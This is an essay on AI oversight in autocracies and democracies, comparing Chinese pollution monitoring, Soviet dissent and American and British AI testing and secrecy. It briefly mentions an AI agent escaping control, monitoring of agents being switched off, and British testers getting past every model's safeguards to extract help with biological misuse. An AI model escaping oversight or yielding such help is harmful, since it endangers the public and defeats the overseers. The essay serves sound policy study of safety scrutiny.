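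A government could use similar technology on AI. Meters in data centres could report unusually large training runs, and secure logs could record when someone switched off an agent's monitoring. These records would be much harder for local officials to falsify than written reports.

But a pollution monitor measures the harmful substance itself, whereas a computing meter can show only that a company trained a large model, not whether the model would deceive its operators. To learn that, the ruler would still need tests and honest people to interpret them. Automation also worked because the central government wanted accurate figures and local officials were obstructing it, so it would be much less useful if the ruler preferred not to know.

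### Officials who meet their targets on paper

Chinese coal mines show both what top-down pressure can achieve and how subordinates respond to it. Officially recorded deaths in the mines fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to about 1,400 in 2012, as the government closed many small mines and held officials accountable for accidents.

It had also set each province a "death ceiling" in 2004, a maximum number of deaths from various kinds of accidents. Officials who exceeded it were less likely to be promoted. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang reported in 2017 that many provinces recorded totals just below their ceilings and very few recorded totals just above. Accidental deaths would not cluster just below a target by chance, so some officials had probably changed the numbers. The mines almost certainly became much safer, but the ruler could not tell from the official count exactly how much safer.

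The same could happen if a ruler threatened to punish officials for AI accidents. Some would enforce better safeguards, and others would classify an escaped agent as a software fault, much as local officials in Wuhan kept early COVID-19 cases out of the national reporting system. A ruler can reduce this danger by promising to reward honest reports of failure, but it is hard to make that promise convincing when subordinates know the ruler can change the rules at any time.

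### Public complaints and private ones

Even perfect information does not make officials act. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) studied 24,620 Chinese plants that produce more than 75 percent of the country's industrial air and water pollution. Automatic monitors report the plants' emissions to regulators and the public every hour, yet more than a third still broke the limits at some point in 2019. Most large polluters already had the pollution controls they needed to comply, but sometimes turned them off to save money.

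Buntaine and colleagues randomly assigned each plant to one of three groups for eight months in 2020. When a plant in the first group broke a pollution limit, the researchers did nothing. For the second group, volunteers complained privately to the regulator, the company or both. For the third, volunteers posted a complaint on Weibo and tagged the local regulator. The public and private complaints had much the same wording and gave regulators no new information about the pollution.

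Private complaints reduced later violations by about 25 percent relative to the first group of plants, and public complaints reduced them by more than 60 percent. Public complaints also reduced the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2 percent.

In another part of the experiment, Buntaine and colleagues paid for about ten extra likes and shares on randomly chosen Weibo posts. Regulators became 40 percent more likely to reply and nearly 65 percent more likely to inspect the plant. Interviews suggested that regulators responded because a visible complaint makes a protest seem more likely. Local politicians press regulators to go easy on important employers, but both know that a protest could end their careers.

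This is encouraging evidence that scrutiny can work in an autocracy. Ordinary people publicly accused companies of breaking the law, the authorities allowed it, and the companies polluted less. The private complaints also helped, so a confidential system would be of some use.

The experiment is less encouraging about relying on secret reports alone, because regulators responded most when they feared collective action. A ruler who removed that fear would also remove much of the pressure on officials. The complaints also concerned clear violations of numerical limits, whereas an AI company may be doing something dangerous that breaks no rule, and few people would protest a flaw in a model's training. A ruler with a strong personal fear of losing control of AI could supply the missing pressure, but only for dangers the ruler understood and took seriously.

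### Andrei Sakharov

A ruler could rely on a few trusted scientists and not involve the public at all. But such a scientist can become a political opponent, as the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov did. He was one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and received the state's highest honours for it.

In the late 1950s, Sakharov calculated that radioactive fallout from nuclear tests would eventually cause cancer, genetic damage or other illness in about 10,000 people for every megaton exploded in the atmosphere. The harm would be spread over thousands of years and the whole world, so nobody could identify the victims. The Soviet government let him publish this in 1958, when it had just suspended its own tests and wanted other countries to do the same.

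Three years later, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to resume testing. Sakharov passed him a note of objection at a meeting, and Khrushchev replied in front of the other guests that scientists should make bombs and leave politics to the politicians. In 1962 Sakharov tried and failed to stop a test he thought merely duplicated another. He later had more success by urging a minister to consider banning all tests except those underground. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed such a treaty in 1963.

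Until then he had relied almost entirely on private channels, sometimes successfully. But he had also learned that the government could ignore a correct calculation. In 1967 officials refused to let him publish an article on the dangers of missile defence. The next year he wrote a long essay arguing that humanity could not avoid nuclear war and other disasters without intellectual freedom. It circulated secretly in copies, and the New York Times printed it. The authorities then barred him from classified work.

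Sakharov helped found a human rights committee in 1970 and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975. In 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, the government exiled him to the closed city of Gorky for almost seven years. In 1989 he entered the new Soviet parliament and called for an end to the Communist Party's monopoly on power.

Unlike Sakharov, most Soviet weapons scientists never became dissidents, including Yulii Khariton, who led the main weapons laboratory for over four decades. A ruler could reasonably accept the risk of an occasional Sakharov in return for excellent advice. But Sakharov's case is a good guide to when technical advice becomes political. Fallout was a question for physicists and biologists, but once Sakharov's own government was causing it, objecting to it also meant objecting to the government's decisions. An AI scientist who found a fatal flaw in a military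 system would be in much the same position.

### The environmental movements after Chernobyl

Soviet citizens also used safety concerns to enter politics. After the Chernobyl accident, Mikhail Gorbachev's government began to allow more public discussion, and the environment was one of the less risky subjects. People could gather to complain about a reactor before they could demand independence.

In October 1987 several thousand people marched in Yerevan, the capital of Soviet Armenia, against chemical pollution and a nuclear power plant. The next day a crowd marched there to demand that Nagorno-Karabakh, a mainly Armenian region of neighbouring Azerbaijan, be transferred to Armenia. By the following February, hundreds of thousands were demonstrating over Karabakh. In Lithuania, the new reform movement Sąjūdis helped gather thousands of people in a ring around the Ignalina nuclear plant in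 September 1988. Eighteen months later, a parliament led by Sąjūdis declared independence. In Ukraine, members of the environmental association Green World helped build Rukh, the movement that campaigned for independence.

Jane Dawson's book *Eco-Nationalism* (1996) argues that opposition to nuclear power often stood in for nationalism in these republics. Later events support this view. The antinuclear movements lost much of their support once people could campaign for independence directly. Armenia restarted its nuclear plant in 1995 because it badly needed electricity, and Lithuania ran Ignalina until 2009, closing it as a condition of joining the European Union.

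Like the example of Tunisia's trade unions, this history gives a ruler reason to distrust even a safety group with no political aims. Many antinuclear campaigners sincerely feared another Chernobyl, but they were just as useful to the independence movements. The history does not show that a safety group can threaten a secure dictatorship, since Gorbachev had already loosened his control and the movements grew because he let them.

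### Can foreign governments trust secret findings?

Even if a ruler overcomes all these problems and knows exactly how dangerous the country's AI is, other governments still do not. A careful ruler and a reckless one would both announce that their models were safe, so foreigners learn very little from the announcement. A rival government that assumes the worst may rush its own AI development, which endangers the careful ruler too.

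China has had this problem with pollution. In 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings of fine particles, which were more detailed than the official figures and usually showed worse pollution. Greenstone and colleagues report that the readings led the Chinese public to doubt the official numbers, and that the government built the automated network partly to regain their trust. They also note that China was reluctant to let other countries verify its carbon emissions until the Paris Agreement set up a common system.

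A ruler can reassure foreigners without freeing the press. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's territory. Many autocracies accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who measure nuclear material and report to other governments. Foreign inspectors could similarly check a data centre's computing records or repeat an agreed test of a model.

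An autocrat who accepted international inspections would give up secrecy, and the military would probably object. But a foreign inspector who reports to a treaty body does not help dissidents meet or publish. A ruler who worries more about revolt than espionage may find such inspections easier to accept than a domestic watchdog.

### What a ruler can separate from politics

The evidence suggests that separability is high for some kinds of AI scrutiny and very low for others.

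| Kind of scrutiny | Separability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical tests of models | High | A few vetted experts can run them in private |
| Sensors and automatic logs | High | They inform the ruler without bringing citizens together |
| Confidential incident reports | High for routine faults, lower when a powerful person is at fault | Most technical faults are no use to an opposition, but officials can suppress or punish embarrassing reports |
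| Inspections by foreigners | Fairly high | They reveal secrets to other states but do little to help opponents organise |
| Public complaints about private companies | Medium | China often tolerates them, but officials respond because they fear unrest |
| Public accusation of state-backed companies | Low | The accusation also reaches the officials who own or protect the company |
| Independent associations | Low | Members can turn the organisation to another purpose |
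| Criticism of the ruler's own AI projects | Very low | It questions the ruler's judgement and right to decide |

An autocrat who used the first three kinds well could catch many serious problems, including weak safeguards, stolen models and dangerous behaviour in tests, with far less political damage than freeing the press would cause. In the threshold model, a yearly risk of about 3 percent could justify scrutiny for such a ruler, provided that scrutiny still removed half the danger. The general claim that autocracies cannot obtain good safety information is therefore too strong.

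The argument holds up better for the most powerful projects. As AI becomes more important to armies and economies, the most capable systems are likely to belong to the state or to companies close to it. A private company's mistake is useful news to a ruler, who can punish the company and take credit for the fix. But if the ruler personally ordered a military AI programme and set its deadline, an inspector who reports that it is unsafe is telling the ruler to give up the programme or admit a mistake.

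Like any leader, a ruler who feared losing control of the system might still welcome such a report. But the inspector has to guess how the ruler will react, and could be punished severely for guessing wrong. If the ruler ignores the warning, the inspector has no one else to tell, because an autocracy lacks the independent courts and newspapers that could act on it elsewhere.

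## Do democracies supply this scrutiny in practice?

Free courts and newspapers can act on a warning about AI only after someone has found the danger, and democracies spend little on looking for it. A sceptic can therefore argue that democracies permit scrutiny without supplying it. People in a free country may know little more than people in an unfree one if nobody pays for tests, officials withhold results and companies refuse access. The United States is the most important case because American companies build most of the strongest models.

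### The American testing centre

The US government tests frontier models mainly through the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when it examined DeepSeek's models in 2025, but the Trump administration, which prefers to call AI "super intelligence", has since renamed it. Developers take part voluntarily. According to the James Madison Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their models for testing before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have since done the same.

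ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes disarray at CAISI, a small agency. In April its new director lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been filling in since. CAISI gets $10 million a year. If a skilled tester costs the government $250,000 a year, that would pay for 40 testers and leave nothing for computing. METR's donors committed seven times CAISI's annual budget in six months.

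CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Developers and officials can still use unpublished results, but outsiders can't check them the way they could check the DeepSeek tests. America's car safety regulator, by contrast, publishes its crash test results.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes decisions on AI. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been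 asked to report informally to a White House office.

Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. They have a point, since an obscure office with $10 million is easy to ignore, while a tester the president listens to might get a dangerous release delayed. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the industry. It would also have its own motive, because a report that a company was breaking its promises under the White House Accord would embarrass the president as well as the company. Closeness to the White House probably makes the centre's private advice more influential but its public statements less trustworthy. The centre could both advise the president and reliably inform the public if a law required it to publish, but no such law exists.

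In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to give CAISSI enough money and expertise to keep up with frontier models. Their letter, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, also calls for testing by the national laboratories and qualified outsiders. A White House would find it harder to silence several testers than one.

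### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, or roughly $80 million a year, although Britain has far fewer frontier developers. It also publishes more. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on tests of more than 30 models. The institute's testers got past the safeguards of every system they examined, but doing so was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to extract help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that other evaluators can run similar tests.

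The British institute is no more independent of its government than CAISI is, since it belongs to the science and technology ministry. That ministry also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and the government signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. The institute also cannot compel anyone to take part, and Anthropic refused to submit a model in September 2026. The report on trends does not name the two models it compares, so a customer could not use it to choose the safer one.

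| | CAISSI (United States) | AI Security Institute (Britain) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Place in government | Commerce Department, with staff also reporting informally to the White House | Science and technology ministry |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Publication | Has stopped publishing its safety reports | Publishes research, testing software and some results, often without naming models |

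Britain and the United States are both democracies with a free press, so their political systems can't explain an eightfold difference in spending. Britain, unlike the United States, decided to build a strong testing institute.

### The unreleased White House framework

The American government also keeps its rules for reviewing models secret. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework under which the government would review frontier models before release. They finished it by the August deadline, a White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House planned to show the details only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

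Some details of the Trump administration's AI framework have leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and excludes open models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, and that the tests used for that decision may be classified. The public doesn't know the thresholds, or which "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models.

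Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the document is still changing. There may be good reason to keep test questions secret, but Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that this was no reason to hide how the programme works. In September, twenty-eight groups from left and right, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, called for the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements and structure in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that it might withhold some passages, but warned that rules known only to the largest companies would put smaller ones at a disadvantage.

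Secret rules make it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the export-control order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June rested on no formal testing or agreed threshold. Because the administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic, outsiders couldn't tell whether it feared the technology or wanted to hurt the company. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the new framework "voluntary" in name only. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory version, since Congress has not authorised one. But a company that depends on the government's goodwill may comply rather than sue.

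On September 1 the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) said in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 main records.

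Even so, the law required the government to list what it was withholding. The list includes the framework, which is seven pages long and dated July 31, and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The earliest message is dated June 25, so officials were apparently choosing who got access five weeks before they finished the rules.

### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

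Companies can use the courts against their critics too. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, who wanted to stop it from becoming a more conventional business. It served subpoenas (legally enforceable demands for documents) on at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the change, according to NBC News. A sheriff's deputy delivered one at home during dinner to Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for Encode, an advocacy group then campaigning for SB 53. OpenAI sought his private messages with California legislators, former OpenAI employees and students.

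Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding groups that had taken Musk's side. Musk had given money to one recipient, the Future of Life Institute, in its early years, so the question had some basis. But the demands went well beyond funding. Tyler Johnston's small watchdog, the Midas Project, had to account for its contacts with journalists and congressional offices about OpenAI's restructuring. Johnston said the group received no money from Musk, and that insurers later refused to cover it because of the subpoena. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly said the subpoenas did not seem great.

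The critics kept talking, and SB 53 became law. An American subpoena is much milder than a visit from the Wuhan police. But legal costs that are minor for a large company could ruin a three-person charity, and people who might have founded a similar group will have noticed that risk.

### What classification would change

Trade secrecy already hides most of what AI companies know, through redactions, confidentiality contracts and the law. The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, not companies, and exempts confidential business information that companies give to agencies. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court widened this exemption by ruling that companies need not show that disclosure would seriously harm their competitive position. The government applied the same exemption to the 28 messages about trusted partners, because it had drawn the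 names from AI companies' customer lists.

Secrecy would increase if frontier AI became a military project. American officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, with nuclear weapons design as the main exception. A private company's research is therefore mostly unclassified today, but research under a secret defence contract would be classified. Auditors would need security clearances, which the government can refuse or revoke. Employees could still take a concern to an inspector general or to Congress's intelligence committees, but could go to prison for telling a newspaper. Companies would no longer publish system cards for outside critics to examine.

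The military is already reluctant to share information about AI. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) describes a news outlet's lawsuit over the Pentagon's refusal to say how its senior officials use chatbots.

American rules forbid officials to classify information just to hide mistakes, but courts are reluctant to check. In 1948 an Air Force B-29 crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, killing nine people. Three widows sued and asked for the accident report. The government said that releasing it would endanger national security, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. When a victim's daughter found the declassified report in 2000, it contained little about the secret equipment but showed that the Air Force had failed to fit heat shields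 meant to prevent engine fires.

A secret AI project in a democracy would still differ from one in an autocracy, because elected opponents of the president sit on the intelligence committees and can hold up the project's funding. But perhaps only a few dozen people can ask questions about it, and most of them have no technical training.

### What the press, Congress and the courts have exposed

Despite this secrecy, reporters, legislators and litigants have revealed much that companies and officials had not disclosed. In one of the clearest cases, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta rulebook in August 2025. The rulebook, which ran to more than 200 pages, allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and deleted the passage after Reuters asked about it.

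Senate hearings have worked partly by setting a deadline for companies. In September 2025, Matthew Raine, whose teenage son had died by suicide, told senators that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide to the boy 1,275 times. Hours before the hearing, OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers.

OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to subpoena critics, but the suit also exposed some of the company's secrets. In testimony that became public in November 2025, its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, confirmed writing a 52-page memo that accused Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. Board members had read the memo before they briefly removed Altman two years earlier, but they had told the public only that he had not been consistently candid.

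State governments have been more aggressive than the federal government. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following Florida in June, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. California sued in November over the attack on Hugging Face. Complaints contain only allegations, but if these cases continue, OpenAI will have to hand over internal documents. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted records of safety incidents and safeguards.

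| Route | What became public | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Press | OpenAI's exit contracts; Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India; Meta's rules for chatbots and children; which models the White House framework covers | Whatever nobody leaked |
| Senate hearings | William Saunders's account of how easily OpenAI's engineers could have stolen its models; Raine's account of his son's conversations | Internal records that could confirm or refute the testimony |
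| Musk's lawsuit | Sutskever's memo and the board's reasons for distrusting Altman | Documents under court seal |
| State lawsuits | Detailed allegations about harm to ChatGPT users and about the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's internal documents, unless the cases reach that stage |
| Federal Trade Commission | That an inquiry exists, and roughly what it covers | The records themselves, which the law generally keeps confidential |
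| Records lawsuit | The dates, lengths and subjects of 30 withheld documents | The documents |

Most of these disclosures concern broken promises, poor management or harm to individual users. The press and the courts are good at investigating cases that involve a victim, a contract or a lie. Nobody has yet used a hearing or a lawsuit to uncover a dangerous ability that a developer had hidden, and a journalist would struggle to recognise one. Finding such abilities still depends on testers with access to the models, such as METR and CAISI.

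### Can an unused right be taken up later?

Defenders of democracy can answer that citizens keep the right to demand scrutiny even when they neglect to use it. Congress could multiply CAISSI's budget next year and order it to publish, and a new president could release the framework. In a September letter, a second coalition asked the Senate for binding standards and compulsory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Its members needed no permission to organize, whereas Chinese citizens would first have to win the right to make such a request.

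How much this is worth depends on how much time there is. If a democracy has a 20 percent chance each year of introducing serious scrutiny, the chance that it does so is about 99 percent within 20 years but 36 percent within two. Protect Democracy told the court in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the value of the records it wanted "is measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the secret review. The government took 12 weeks to refuse the request.

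In democracies, free speech has sometimes taken decades to expose abuses. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the American atomic weapons programme injected 18 people with plutonium, mostly without their informed consent. In 1947 an official ordered that papers on human experiments stay secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. By the time the journalist Eileen Welsome named several of the victims in the *Albuquerque Tribune* in 1993, nearly all 18 were dead. A presidential committee then investigated the whole programme.

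Rights also need people and institutions to exercise them. Experienced testers who leave CAISI for better-paid work won't return as soon as Congress changes its mind, and a new team may need years to learn the job.

The defence weakens further when a government punishes people for using their rights. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's limits on military uses of its models. In August a federal judge called the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The ruling is good evidence that American courts still protect a company that defies the president. But it came about six months after the Pentagon announced its decision, and few auditors or charities could wait that long. If enough of them keep quiet to avoid trouble,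 scrutiny will decline even though the law still protects the right to speak.

Free speech isn't enough to ensure scrutiny when private companies hold the information. A journalist may publish anything about an unreleased model but has no right to see it. Only a law can change that. Democracies have an advantage here because campaigners can openly push for one, as Encode did with SB 53, although the companies can lobby too, with far more money.

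### Regime type or commercial incentive?

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index grades companies on information sharing, which allows a rough comparison between American and Chinese companies. On the usual American scale, where an A counts as 4 points and a D as 1, the five American companies average 2.2 and the three Chinese ones 0.9. That gap is 1.3 points, but Anthropic is 2.3 points ahead of xAI, which operates under the same laws. The French company Mistral scores no better than DeepSeek. Nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and the institute's grades partly reflect whether companies share its views. Still, the differences among companies in democracies are at least as large as the average difference between American and Chinese companies.

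Commercial incentives explain much of this secrecy. Developers everywhere fear rivals, lawsuits and bad publicity, and a company that hopes to win customers by seeming responsible will publish more than one that does not. But commercial incentives don't explain CAISI's troubles very well, because OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Political incentives explain them better, since a testing centre is a form of disaster preparation, which American voters seldom reward.

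Regime type affects how people can challenge secrecy more than whether secrecy occurs. Companies in San Francisco and Beijing both hide embarrassing test results, and the US and Chinese governments both keep some of their rules secret. But in the United States, a nonprofit sued the White House over its unreleased AI framework, and 28 groups publicly backed its demand. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that opposition politicians were still pushing for answers. These efforts have not got the framework released, but nobody has been imprisoned for them.
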